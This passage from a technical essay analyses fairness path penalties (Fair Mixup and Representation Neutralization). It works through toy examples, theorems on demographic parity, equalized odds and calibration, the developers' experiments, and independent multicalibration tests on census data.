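The slope of m(t) is m(1) − m(0) at every t. This is g or −g, depending on which group comes first. The sign cancels in the product, so D = ggᵀ and the two penalties have the same solution. Both numerical examples above also hold for the path penalty, as long as the bill and water scores are linear in the input.

This confirms that, as with the straight-line paths discussed earlier, any advantage of the path penalty must come from nonlinearity. The manifold version blends the features Φ directly, which also makes m(t) a straight line. It therefore differs from a gap penalty only if something nonlinear follows the blending, such as a hidden layer in the head or the conversion of a score into a probability. Chuang and Mroueh used heads with hidden layers, but when they blended representations of faces, the average output was still almost linear along the path,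 so the two penalties must have been nearly equal in size for those trained models.

With nonlinear features, D equals ggᵀ plus a second matrix that measures how much the slope m′(t) varies along the path. This second matrix can suppress a feature that has the same average in both groups. Suppose the only feature is x², where x might be how far a pixel's brightness lies above or below its usual value. Suppose also that x averages zero on both backgrounds, and that x² averages 1.5 for waterbirds and 0.5 for landbirds. If each background has as many waterbirds as landbirds, x² averages 1 on both. The gap is zero, so a gap penalty leaves the feature's weight at 1.

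In a blend of two unrelated pictures, bright and dark spots partly cancel. The average of the squared blend is (1 − t)² + t², which falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway and then rises back to 1. Its slope is 4t − 2, and the square of the slope integrates to 4/3, so with γ = 9 and κ = 1 the weight drops to 1/(1 + 12) = 1/13. The path penalty suppresses a useful feature here because blending reduces contrast, and this has nothing to do with the background. In other datasets the second matrix may well suppress features that reveal the attribute. Proposition 3 holds in both cases and gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

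### Useful features usually differ between the groups

In the example with g = (0, 1), the bill score had the same average on both backgrounds. This is unusual when there is a spurious correlation to remove, because if waterbirds are more common on water, any feature that identifies waterbirds will also be more common there.

The twelve invented bird pictures show the effect. The bill feature is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, and the water feature is 1 for birds on water and 0 for birds on land. Waterbirds make up four of the six birds on water and two of the six on land, so g = (1/3, 1). The same counts give d = (1, 1/3). The table gives the solutions for the same penalty weights, 9 and 1. The equalized odds version has one squared gap for each true label.

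| Penalty | Weight on bill | Weight on water | Gap on the twelve pictures | Gap if each kind were half on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Demographic parity | 0.82 | −0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Equalized odds | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The demographic parity penalty makes the model use the background in reverse instead of ignoring it, lowering the score of every bird on water to offset the higher number of waterbirds there. The equalized odds version compares birds of the same kind, whose bills do not differ between backgrounds, so it removes almost all the weight on water and none of the weight on the bill.

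He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general for linear scores. If the label and the attribute are correlated, and the average features are the same in both groups, no linear score can distinguish the labels on average without also differing between the groups within at least one label. They also looked for this effect in 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using four image encoders. After they removed the difference between the group averages, the sensitive attribute was still detectable among pictures with the same label for all four encoders.

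The penalty can suppress legitimate features even when it compares groups within a label. In one version of the four-point example, water hides the feet of some waterbirds. Visible feet then differ between the groups within a label, so both versions of the penalty suppress them. The formulas contain only averages, which do not show why the groups differ.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the appropriate comparison depends on how the data arose. They studied predictors whose output would stay the same if the attribute alone were changed. If the label causes the input, as a bird's species determines much of its photograph, the predictions are independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label, as the text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful, and a hidden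 common cause links the label to the attribute, the predictions are independent of the attribute overall. They warn that enforcing the wrong condition can discard more information than necessary.

### The minimum cost of closing the gap

Proposition 2 might overstate the damage, since a flexible network has more options than a weighted sum of fixed features. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated the least damage that any predictor can do, linear or not. Compared with the best possible predictor, one with no gap in its average predictions has an extra squared error of at least

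p₀p₁Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two groups, Δ is the gap of the best predictor, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the input explains. A path penalty of zero implies a gap of zero, so the same minimum applies to a network that reduces Fair Mixup's demographic parity penalty to zero on the whole population.

If the twelve pictures stood for the whole population, the best predictor would identify every bird correctly and have a gap of 1/3. A model with access to the background has R² = 1, so its minimum error under demographic parity is ¼ × 1/9, or about 0.03. A model with access to only the bill has R² = 1/9, which raises the minimum to 0.25, the error from predicting 0.5 for every bird. Demographic parity therefore adds much more error when a model ignores the background than when it uses the background to compensate.

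The drop in predictive performance grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so halving the gap causes only a quarter of the drop that closing it would. Hounzinhin and colleagues note that the drop is largest when the best prediction is closely aligned with group membership, as in the example with g = (1, 1).

In the linear case, a more careful projection cannot save the useful part of a feature. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compares methods that remove the same direction from a representation but differ in how they preserve the rest. It proves that a linear classifier retrained afterwards without weight decay makes the same predictions whichever method is used. How much linear information about the label is lost therefore depends only on which direction is removed.

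Adversarial removal, which trains a representation so that a second classifier cannot recover the unwanted feature, has a related problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that this method can fail when the feature and the label agree in the hardest examples, because the clean representation then need not have the lowest training loss.

### The neutralization theorem

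RNF retrains only the head, and Du and colleagues proved a bound on how differently the retrained head treats the two groups. The quantity they bound is a difference in average loss, where the loss compares the head's output with the teacher's probability p instead of the true label:

L(h(z), p) = (1 − p) · ℓ(h(z), 0) + p · ℓ(h(z), 1)

Here ℓ(h(z), 0) and ℓ(h(z), 1) are the losses if the label were 0 or 1. The theorem has four assumptions:

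- For any two inputs, the distance between their representations is at most K times the difference between the teacher's predictions.
- Both ℓ(h(z), 0) and ℓ(h(z), 1) are at most B for every input.
- For any pair with one member from each group, the teacher's predictions differ by at most r.
- At the midpoint of such a pair, the gradient of L with respect to the representation has length at most s.

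The conclusion is

| average loss in group 0 − average loss in group 1 | ≤ r(K · s + B)

Retraining can reduce s, the slope of the loss at the midpoint, but even at s = 0 the bound is still r · B. Retraining can't change r, which depends only on the teacher, and it can't make B small, because no prediction is close to both 0 and 1. With squared error, B is at least 0.25 for any head.

The remaining term can be large, because the theorem does not limit the pairs to people with the same true label. If the teacher gives one man a 95% chance of a high income and one woman 5%, r is at least 0.9. The bound is then at least 0.9B, and two average losses between 0 and B cannot differ by more than B. Softening the teacher's predictions lowers that minimum for r to about 0.63 at a temperature of 2 and 0.29 at 5, but the softening happens before the head starts to learn.

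The assumption about the encoder is also hard to satisfy. Taken literally, it requires any two people with the same teacher prediction to have identical representations, so the representation could not contain gender separately from predicted income. RNF exists because representations do contain such information. In a finite dataset where no two predictions are exactly equal, a large enough K always satisfies the assumption, but a larger K weakens the bound. If two people's predictions differ by 0.001 and their representations are a distance of 1 apart, K must be at least 1,000.

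The theorem concerns the midpoint loss, and neither its assumptions nor its proof involves the smoothing loss, which is RNF's path penalty. Its result therefore allows the head to give opposite predictions for the two groups. Suppose the teacher predicts 0.45 for an example from group 0 and 0.55 for one from group 1, and the head's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between them. At the midpoint the head outputs 0.5, which is the target, so with squared error the slope of the loss there is zero. The average loss is 0.45 in both groups, so the difference between them is also zero.

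The bound itself can also fail, because the proof replaces the loss with a second-order Taylor approximation around the midpoint. For example, the same pair could have representations a distance of 1 apart, with a head that outputs 0.5 from the group 0 example to just past the midpoint and then climbs to 1. Networks with piecewise linear units, like those of Du and colleagues, can bend this way. All four assumptions hold with r = 0.1, K = 10, B = 1 and s = 0, so the bound is 0.1, but the actual losses are 0.25 and 0.45, a difference of 0.2. The smoothing loss would penalise the climb, so a theorem that included it might rule this case out.

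### Deep networks, individual predictions and changed correlations

Propositions 2 and 3 hold the features fixed, but a deep network learns its features while the penalty acts on them. It could, for example, learn a new feature that combines bill and background and has the same average in both groups. The simplified loss also gives correctly classified and misclassified birds equal weight, whereas the usual loss puts more weight on mistakes.

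Removing the difference in average features does not guarantee a small gap for a nonlinear head. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal average features are equivalent to parity for every linear classifier, but a hidden layer can still detect differences in spread or in combinations of features.

No result on either method bounds the difference between the training gap and the gap on new data, although this difference was the reason for penalising the path. General bounds exist, such as the one in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), which is tighter when the model depends less on its training sample and looser when either group is small. A path penalty might reduce that dependence, but neither proposition shows that it does.

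The proofs also don't cover individual predictions, because both penalties constrain only averages. In an example from Chuang and Mroueh, both groups have an average prediction of 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts 60% of one group and all of the other.

Finally, the correlation may differ where the model is used. The last column of the table above gives the gap if half the birds of each kind were on water. The model with the demographic parity penalty has a gap of 0.06 on its training pictures and 0.21 on the new ones, now in favour of birds on land, because it still corrects for a correlation that is absent from the new pictures.

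Veitch and colleagues do prove a guarantee for changed correlations, for predictors whose output never changes when only the attribute does. Among these predictors, the one with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss on data where the correlation has changed, provided that the label causes the input and the overall frequency of each label stays the same. A model with a path penalty of zero may not belong to this class. One model in the four-point example had a Fair Mixup penalty of zero, but all its predictions changed when the background changed.

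## The developers' experiments

The proofs do not establish whether a path penalty helps a real network, so the main evidence for both methods comes from the experiments their developers published in 2021. The developers trained small networks, with two to about twenty layers.

### Fair Mixup on records, faces and comments

Chuang and Mroueh compared Fair Mixup with standard training, the gap penalty and adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier so that a second network cannot guess the sensitive attribute from its predictions. A heavier penalty usually reduces the gap but worsens predictions, so they trained each method with several penalty weights and plotted the results as a curve. They published the curves without the underlying numbers.

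One axis of each plot is the gap and the other is average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the examples. To calculate it, we sort the examples from highest predicted probability to lowest, note at each positive example what share of the list so far is positive, and average these shares. In the table of twelve invented bird pictures, the top five are all waterbirds and the sixth waterbird comes eighth, so the average precision is (5 × 1 + 6/8) / 6 = 0.96.

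On Adult, Chuang and Mroueh trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units ten times per setting, each time on a new random split of the records. Fair Mixup had a better trade-off between average precision and the demographic parity gap than every alternative. For the equalized odds gap, it was only slightly better than the gap penalty. Fair Mixup sometimes had higher average precision than standard training, so its penalty probably also reduced ordinary overfitting. Among models with similar average precision, it had the shortest path and the smallest demographic parity gap.

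For CelebA, the developers trained an 18-layer network on three tasks: recognising smiles, wavy hair and "attractive" faces. They included the last only as an illustration and said such classifiers are not ethical. They chose these labels because each is more common in one gender. Men make up 34.6% of the smiling faces, 18.4% of those with wavy hair and 22.7% of those labelled "attractive". Fair Mixup beat the alternatives by a large margin on demographic parity, and blending representations worked better than blending pixels. Blending representations also gave the best trade-offs for equalized odds.

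Blending representations produced an almost straight path, which makes the path penalty nearly the same as a gap penalty. The shape of the path can therefore hardly explain why this blending worked so well. Some of the benefit may come from the randomness of the blends, since training uses new ones at every step, but Chuang and Mroueh did not test this.

The third dataset contained 22,835 online comments that mention black or Asian people. Annotators had marked 18.8% of the comments about black people as toxic, and 6.4% of those about Asian people. A three-layer network classified the comments from their fixed BERT representations, again with ten runs per setting. Fair Mixup had the best trade-off for both gaps. However, a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of about 0.188 − 0.064 = 0.124 on these comments, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

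### The gap penalty wins on training data

Chuang and Mroueh also plotted the trade-offs on Adult's training records to check whether the gap penalty overfits. The gap penalty did better than Fair Mixup on these records, as expected, because it directly minimises the plotted quantity, but Fair Mixup did better on the test records.

This reversal is the paper's best evidence that a gap penalty overfits and that a path penalty overfits less. It doesn't show that the penalty has to follow the path between the groups. A regulariser that makes the output vary less in every direction might also reduce overfitting, and the experiments included neither ordinary mixup nor a general gradient penalty.

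The advantage on equalized odds was also fragile. Two groups can have the same average prediction but receive different decisions, so Chuang and Mroueh repeated the Adult comparison with a stricter measure. It turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions at nine cut-offs, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averages the gap in decisions between the groups. In their example of two groups whose predictions both average 0.6, the ordinary gap is zero and the stricter one is 0.47.

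On this measure, Fair Mixup still had the best trade-off for demographic parity. For equalized odds, it was about level with the gap penalty and ahead only where the gap was small. The results were similar when the developers returned to the ordinary measure and cut the network from 200 hidden units to 50. Equalized odds is usually the better target when the label and the attribute are correlated, so Fair Mixup's clearest gains on Adult, for demographic parity, are on the less relevant criterion.

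Either measure can fall because a model has become fairer or because it has become less confident. Suppose we move all twelve bird predictions halfway towards their average of 0.45, so that 0.9 becomes 0.675 and 0.1 becomes 0.275. Their order stays the same, so average precision is still 0.96, and every prediction stays on the same side of 0.5. But the demographic parity gap falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the stricter version falls from 0.56 to 0.30. The usual loss discourages this shrinking, but we cannot rule it out from a plot of average precision against the gap.

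### Representation Neutralization on three datasets

Du and colleagues calculated their parity ratio by dividing the share of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group by the share in the other group, so a ratio of 1 means equal shares. Their equalized odds gap adds the difference between the groups' shares among people with the favourable label to the difference among everyone else, without taking absolute values, so differences of −0.10 and +0.10 would add up to zero. The gap defined earlier, which uses absolute values, is at least as large as the absolute value of each figure below.

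The developers tested RNF on the Adult dataset, the medical survey MEPS, and classifying wavy hair in CelebA, averaging ten runs for each point on their trade-off curves. They compared it with standard training, adversarial training of the encoder, and a gap penalty for equalized odds. RNF with guessed groups did about as well as adversarial training, and sometimes better, even though adversarial training used the true groups. Giving RNF the true groups improved its fairness results by 10% on average.

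The gap penalty, however, matched RNF with true groups on equalized odds for all three datasets, but barely improved the parity ratio. This resembles the Adult results for Fair Mixup, where the path penalty had at most a small advantage on equalized odds. Du and colleagues did not compare RNF with Fair Mixup, so neither paper shows which method works better.

For MEPS, Du and colleagues published exact figures for several variants:

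| Training on MEPS | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.862 | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| RNF, random groups | 0.856 | 0.902 | −0.163 |
| RNF, groups guessed with a standard model | 0.842 | 0.936 | −0.128 |
| RNF, groups guessed with a more biased model | 0.839 | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| The same, retraining only the last layer | 0.837 | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| Gap penalty on the encoder, then RNF | 0.834 | 0.980 | −0.049 |
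| Adversarial training of the encoder, then RNF | 0.826 | 0.971 | −0.085 |

The full method, with groups inferred with the more biased model, cut the equalized odds gap roughly in half but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, or about 73 extra mistakes among the 3,168 people in the test set. Random variation is probably too small to explain the main fairness gains. Across five runs on Adult, the standard deviation was 0.004 for accuracy, 0.006 for the parity ratio and 0.005 for the equalized odds gap.

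The most informative control is the variant with random groups, which pairs people with the same label without using their race. It still achieved 37% of the full method's improvement in the parity ratio and 42% of its improvement in the equalized odds gap. Du and colleagues explain that some random pairs differ in race by chance, but the softened targets or the general flattening of the output might also contribute. A run that paired only people of the same race would help to separate these explanations, but their comparison doesn't include one.

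Accuracy also fell less with random groups. It dropped by 0.6 points while the parity ratio rose by 0.036, a gain of 0.060 per point of accuracy lost, compared with 0.043 for the full method. The first improvements in fairness tend to reduce accuracy the least, so this doesn't prove that random pairing is more efficient. Testing that would require raising the penalty weight for random groups until both variants had the same accuracy. Du and colleagues used the same settings for both, so the table shows different points on what may be similar trade-off curves.

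They also examined what the head had learned from Adult by training one linear classifier to predict gender from the representation and another to imitate the head, then comparing the directions of the two classifiers' weights. The cosine similarity between the "male" and "positive" directions was 0.272 after standard training and 0.075 after RNF, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This drop is evidence that the head relies less on gender, and it is more direct evidence than a smaller gap. But the second classifier is only a linear approximation of a head with several layers. Some features that help to predict income also differ between men and women, so the similarity would also fall if the head stopped using those features.

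### Separating the path penalty from the rest

Fair Mixup's comparison with the gap penalty comes closest to isolating the effect of a path penalty. Both methods add one term to the usual loss, and presumably both used balanced batches, since the paper describes the batches by dataset, not by method. If so, the difference in results comes from measuring the slope at blends instead of the difference between the ends. The comparison does not show whether the blends have to connect the two groups, because no run blended pairs at random.

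RNF combines training on midpoints, softened targets and a path penalty called the smoothing loss. Du and colleagues varied the weight of the smoothing loss to draw their curves, but they don't identify a run without it in the main text or the appendix. The instructions published with their code recommend weights from 0 to 0.035 for MEPS, so one end of the MEPS curve may be a run without the smoothing loss. Readers can't tell from the paper how much of the improvement occurs without it.

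The smoothing loss is not negligible at the largest recommended weight. The four-point model that uses only the background has a smoothing loss of 1.20, which adds 0.042 to the total loss at that weight. The midpoint loss adds about as much when the head misses its target by 0.2.

One variant of the method retrains only the last layer. This layer computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability, so its output can only rise or only fall along the path between two representations. The smoothing loss therefore mostly reflects how far apart the predictions for the two examples are. On MEPS, this variant was slightly fairer than the full method at almost the same accuracy.

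On CelebA, the parity ratio rose from 0.836 to 0.966 and the equalized odds gap narrowed from −0.290 to −0.052, while accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.1%. Some of that improvement may reflect the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Still, RNF seems to work without controlling what happens in the middle of the path. Comparing the two ends of each pair might work as well.

### A smaller gap is not yet robustness

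Both teams tested their models on data from the same source as the training data, so the label and the attribute were about as strongly correlated in the test data as in the training data. A smaller gap on such data means that the model treats the groups more alike at that level of correlation. The model is robust to a changed correlation only if it keeps performing well when the correlation weakens or reverses. A model can have a small gap without being robust if it compensates for the training correlation, as the bird classifier did when it learned to use the background in reverse.

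Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, measured how existing fairness methods cope with such changes, using logistic regression. One of the methods, FairBatch, adjusts how often training draws each group. On synthetic data, it had a demographic parity gap of 0.108 when the correlation in the test data was a tenth of its training value. When they first resampled the training data to match the new correlation, the gap was 0.003. (They measured the largest difference between a group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate.)

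When the correlation was half its training value, adversarial debiasing had a gap of 0.032 without the resampling and 0.017 with it, compared with 0.173 for standard training. So a change in the correlation can reduce a fairness method's benefit without eliminating it.

The problem also occurs in real data. Adult, which both 2021 teams used, dates from the 1990s, and Roh and colleagues found a different correlation between gender and income in census data from the 2010s. When they trained on the old data and tested on the new, the fairness methods again did better with resampling. Resampling requires some knowledge of the new correlation, which they estimated from 1,000 of the newer records.

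Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, proved that equal treatment within each label guarantees robustness when the label and the attribute both affect the input, neither causes the other, and the overall frequency of each label stays the same. If the predictions for each true label follow the same distribution in both groups, the average loss is then the same however strong the correlation is.

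The proof treats a model's overall accuracy on waterbirds as a weighted average of its accuracy on each background. Suppose a model recognises 95% of waterbirds on water and 55% of waterbirds on land. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, it recognises 93% of them overall. If only half are, it recognises 75%, and if 5% are, 57%. A model that recognises 80% on either background stays at 80% whatever the share on water. Narrowing the gap in accuracy between the two backgrounds also helps, because a change in that share can never change overall accuracy on waterbirds by more than the gap.

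Equal average predictions do not guarantee equal loss. If half the predictions for waterbirds on water are 1 and half are 0, but all are 0.5 on land, the average squared error is 0.50 on water and 0.25 on land. Chuang and Mroueh's stricter measure covers this case better than the ordinary gap.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on the data. It plausibly applies to the photographs of wavy hair if wavy hair looks much the same in men and women, since a person's hair and gender both shape the picture. It fits Adult less well, because education and occupation help determine income. It doesn't fit the comments, because readers judge toxicity from the text. Equalized odds can still be the relevant measure when the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues showed that a predictor that ignores the attribute satisfies equalized odds if the correlation comes only from how the examples were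 selected and the attribute has no other connection with the label.

Makar and D'Amour also tested their argument on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the attribute. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were one sex and 90% of the healthy people were the other. They tested each model on six datasets in which this share ranged from 10% to 95%. Standard training performed best at the training correlation but got worse quickly as the correlation changed. A penalty similar to demographic parity, which made the representations of men and women alike regardless of label, overcorrected.

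The model that performed best on the datasets least like the training data was trained with a penalty on reweighted examples. The weights made sex and pneumonia statistically independent before the penalty compared the sexes. This model did worse than one trained normally when the test data had the same correlation as the training data, so testing only on such data would have favoured the less robust model. A penalty that compared the sexes separately within each label was less stable, because a batch of 64 contains few examples of some combinations of sex and label.

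*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) later found that removing a model's reliance on demographic attributes narrowed fairness gaps on data similar to the training data, but this fairness did not transfer to data from other sources.

A performance gap between groups can also exist without the model relying on the attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presented a separate test for such reliance and reported cases in radiology and dermatology where it did not cause the unequal performance. For instance, the disease may be harder to see in one group. Shrinking the gap in such a case would not remove a spurious correlation, because the model was not using one.

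## Independent tests with many groups

The original experiments with Fair Mixup used two large groups at a time, such as men and women. But people belong to several groups at once, and some of those groups are small. In April 2025, Halevy and colleagues published a test of Fair Mixup with up to 81 overlapping groups defined by race and disability. They also measured fairness differently, by how accurate the predicted probabilities were within each group.

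### Multicalibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of having a job should have one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, where the groups may overlap.

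Halevy and colleagues sorted the predictions into ranges a tenth wide, such as 0.6 to 0.7. For each group and each range they calculated

error = | average prediction − share of people with the positive label |

A group's violation is its largest error in any range, and the worst-group violation is the largest among all the groups. In this invented example, the model predicts whether people have a job:

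| Group | Range | People | Average prediction | Share with a job | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 0.2–0.3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Disabled people | 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| A small racial group | 0.2–0.3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| A small racial group | 0.6–0.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The violation is 0.08 for disabled people and 0.65 for the small racial group, so the worst-group violation is 0.65. The 0.65 comes from one person, who has no job. Even if that person's true chance of having a job were exactly 0.65, the error would have been either 0.35 or 0.65, and 0.455 on average.

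Hébert-Johnson and colleagues intended the definition for sufficiently large groups and exempted a small fraction of each group's members so that nearly empty ranges would not count. Halevy and colleagues dropped the exemption because checking every possible subset of a group would have taken too long. Their smallest groups had about 30 people on average before they split the data into training, validation and test sets. With standard training, the worst-group violation on the employment task was 0.121 when disabled people were the only group and 0.674 with all the groups. Much of that difference is probably noise from ranges with very few people.

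### Thirteen training methods on census data

The data came from the American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. One task was to predict whether a person has a job, and the other was to predict whether a person earns more than the median income in their state. For each task, Halevy and colleagues made 40 datasets, one for each of the ten most populous states in each of the four most recent survey years. The employment datasets cover 7.0 million people in total and the income datasets cover 3.5 million.

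They chose the groups in five ways:

- every racial group with enough data, disabled people, and the disabled members of each racial group (up to 81 groups for employment and 51 for income)
- the same, but only with racial groups above 0.25% of the population
- the same, but only with racial groups at or below 0.25%
- disabled people alone
- disabled people, the rarest racial group, and its disabled members

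For income, the third setting is less varied than it seems. In 28 of the 40 datasets, no racial group was small enough to qualify, so disabled people were the only group.

The 13 training methods use different combinations of Fair Mixup's three components (balanced batches, interpolation and a fairness penalty on the blends) and a fourth, post-processing. In a balanced batch, half the examples now come from one group and half from everyone else. Post-processing corrects a finished model by finding a group and a range of predictions where the average prediction is wrong, shifting those predictions, and repeating until all such errors are small. It learns these shifts from a held-out quarter of the training data, then applies them to new people.

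Standard training has none of the four components, and plain mixup has only interpolation. One method uses balanced batches alone. Three more add blends with averaged labels and train on them in the ordinary way. Four versions of Fair Mixup instead put a path penalty on the blends. Two of these penalties are Chuang and Mroueh's, for demographic parity and equalized odds, and the other two are new and based on prediction errors. The remaining three methods use post-processing, one of them together with plain mixup.

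This design separates the effect of the path penalty from that of balanced batches, which the developers' experiments did not do. Both sets of runs use balanced batches, and apart from the penalty they differ mainly in some details of how the program samples small groups. The network and the method of sampling interpolations also come from Chuang and Mroueh.

### The scores

Halevy and colleagues scored each method relative to standard training by averaging two percentages: the increase in balanced accuracy and the decrease in the worst-group violation. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

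With balanced batches on the income task and disabled people as the only group, balanced accuracy fell from 79.82% to 78.93%, a change of −1.1%. The violation rose from 0.109 to 0.133, which counts as −22%. The average of these two changes is about −11.6, but the published score is −12.29 because the researchers calculated the percentages for each dataset before averaging. Balanced accuracy never fell by more than 1.25% on average, so large negative scores mainly reflect worse calibration.

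| Task and groups | Plain mixup | Balanced batches | Balanced batches and labelled blends | Balanced batches and parity path penalty (Fair Mixup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, all groups | +2.89 | −2.69 | −3.31 | −3.41 |
| Employment, larger racial groups | +3.11 | −2.36 | −3.08 | −2.22 |
| Employment, smaller racial groups | +2.56 | −4.28 | −4.70 | −5.23 |
| Employment, disability alone | −23.20 | +2.08 | +4.50 | +3.84 |
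| Employment, disability and rarest race | +2.03 | −3.76 | −5.35 | −5.29 |
| Income, all groups | +1.22 | −3.04 | −3.10 | −3.34 |
| Income, larger racial groups | +1.30 | −4.26 | −3.51 | −3.39 |
| Income, smaller racial groups | +3.12 | −11.08 | −11.51 | −10.75 |
| Income, disability alone | +3.20 | −12.29 | −10.80 | −10.11 |
| Income, disability and rarest race | +1.63 | −6.34 | −7.27 | −7.67 |

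All four versions of Fair Mixup gained on employment with disability alone, the setting most like its developers' own tests, and lost in every other setting. Plain mixup gained between 1 and 3 points in nine settings and lost heavily in the tenth. Post-processing for multicalibration, which directly corrects the errors being measured, gained about 8 to 12 points in seven settings, and adding plain mixup to it gave the best score in six of the ten settings. With disability alone, however, post-processing made results worse on both tasks.

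Plain mixup's score of −23.20 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The average violation in that setting was 0.121 with both plain mixup and standard training, and balanced accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. That score would require the violation to rise by about 45%. An average of percentage changes can differ from the change in an average, for instance if the violation rose steeply in datasets where it started small, but the difference here is very large. Some of the employment scores for several groups don't match the averages either. With the larger racial groups, balanced batches had a slightly lower average violation than standard training (0.628 against 0.639) but a score of −2.36. For income with disability alone, the two sets of figures roughly agree, so that result is among the more reliable.

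### Balanced batches account for most of the loss

On income with disability alone, balanced batches without blends or a penalty lost 12.29 points. Fair Mixup, which adds the parity penalty to such batches, lost 10.11. So the penalty can't have caused the loss and may have offset a little of it.

Results in the other settings look similar. Adding the parity penalty to balanced batches improved the score in five of the ten settings and worsened it in the other five. The average score was −4.80 with balanced batches alone, −4.81 with labelled blends added and −4.76 with the parity penalty added. When disability was the only group, the penalty added about 2 points on each task, which is weak evidence that it helps when there is just one group.

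The paper gives two accounts of the penalty's effect. According to the introduction, both balancing and the penalty reduce performance, by up to 12.29%. In the discussion, Halevy and colleagues call the penalty's effects inconclusive because they vary by method and setting. The scores support the discussion, and the 12.29% decrease comes from the method that uses balanced batches without the penalty.

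It is less clear why balancing hurts. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model learns less about the majority when each batch contains fewer majority members. Repetition could also contribute. The income datasets contain about 6,250 disabled people on average. If half of each 500-person batch is disabled, the 1,000 training batches draw disabled people 250,000 times, so each appears at least 40 times on average. With random batches, the average would be nearer six or seven if most of the data went to training. A network trained on the same people so often may become overconfident about them, which would damage its calibration on new people.

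With several groups, balancing also lengthens training. The program makes a separate set of batches for each group, so with 81 groups it makes 81 times as many updates as standard training. The loss in those settings may therefore come partly from longer training. The single-group comparison doesn't have this problem, because both methods make the same number of updates.

The penalty may also have been too weak to have much effect. Halevy and colleagues tried only two weights, 0.25 and 0.5, and chose between them using 2022 data from California. For the parity version on employment, they averaged the penalties of all the groups and gave the average a weight of 0.5. With 81 groups, each group's penalty would have a weight of about 0.006. They also reported a single score for each method, which is a less complete comparison than Chuang and Mroueh's trade-off curves.

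### Parity conflicts with calibration

Defenders of Fair Mixup could reply that Chuang and Mroueh designed it for demographic parity and equalized odds, not to improve calibration. Parity and calibration are incompatible when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of members with the positive label.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups to mean that, among the members of a group who receive a score of v, a share v have the positive label. Averaging over the group's scores shows that its average prediction equals its base rate. If base rates differ between groups, their average predictions must differ too, so the demographic parity gap can't be zero.

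In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a program predicts a year ahead that the chance of rain on each of ten winter days is 0.8 in city A and 0.2 in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But their demographic parity gap is 0.6. The forecasts differ by 0.6 among the rainy days and by 0.6 among the dry ones, so the equalized odds gap is 1.2. Either version of Fair Mixup would push the two correct forecasts towards each other. If both ended up at 0.5, each would be wrong by 0.3.

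The conflict with equalized odds also holds in general. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated model can have equal average predictions across groups within each label only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts every label perfectly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes the corresponding result for parity, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

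This reply is right that Halevy and colleagues scored the models on balanced accuracy and calibration, so a method could reduce the parity gap as intended and still get a negative score. But the conflict between parity and those measures does not explain most of the loss, since balanced batches lost about as much without any parity penalty. The two new versions of Fair Mixup penalise differences between the groups' prediction errors instead of the parity gap, so they should not push correct forecasts together, yet their scores averaged −5.44 and −4.83 over the ten settings, no better than the parity version's −4.76.

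Another reason not to treat these scores as a measure of reliance on spurious correlations is that a model can be perfectly calibrated in each group and still rely entirely on the sensitive attribute. For the twelve invented bird pictures, a model that predicts the share of waterbirds on each background, 0.67 on water and 0.33 on land, is perfectly calibrated on both, although it ignores the bird. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary calibration, using a lender that could give every member of a group that group's average chance of repaying. Multicalibration reduces the problem by adding smaller groups, such as the qualified members of a disadvantaged group. But a model can still score better by using race or disability wherever they help to predict the label, and Halevy and colleagues gave their models both as inputs.

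### Other independent re-runs

Few other researchers have tested the path penalties. In *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023) compared Fair Mixup with their own method, which adds labelled blends of examples from chosen subgroups to the training data. They trained a small network on artificial data with ten features and two groups, using five random datasets in each of three scenarios.

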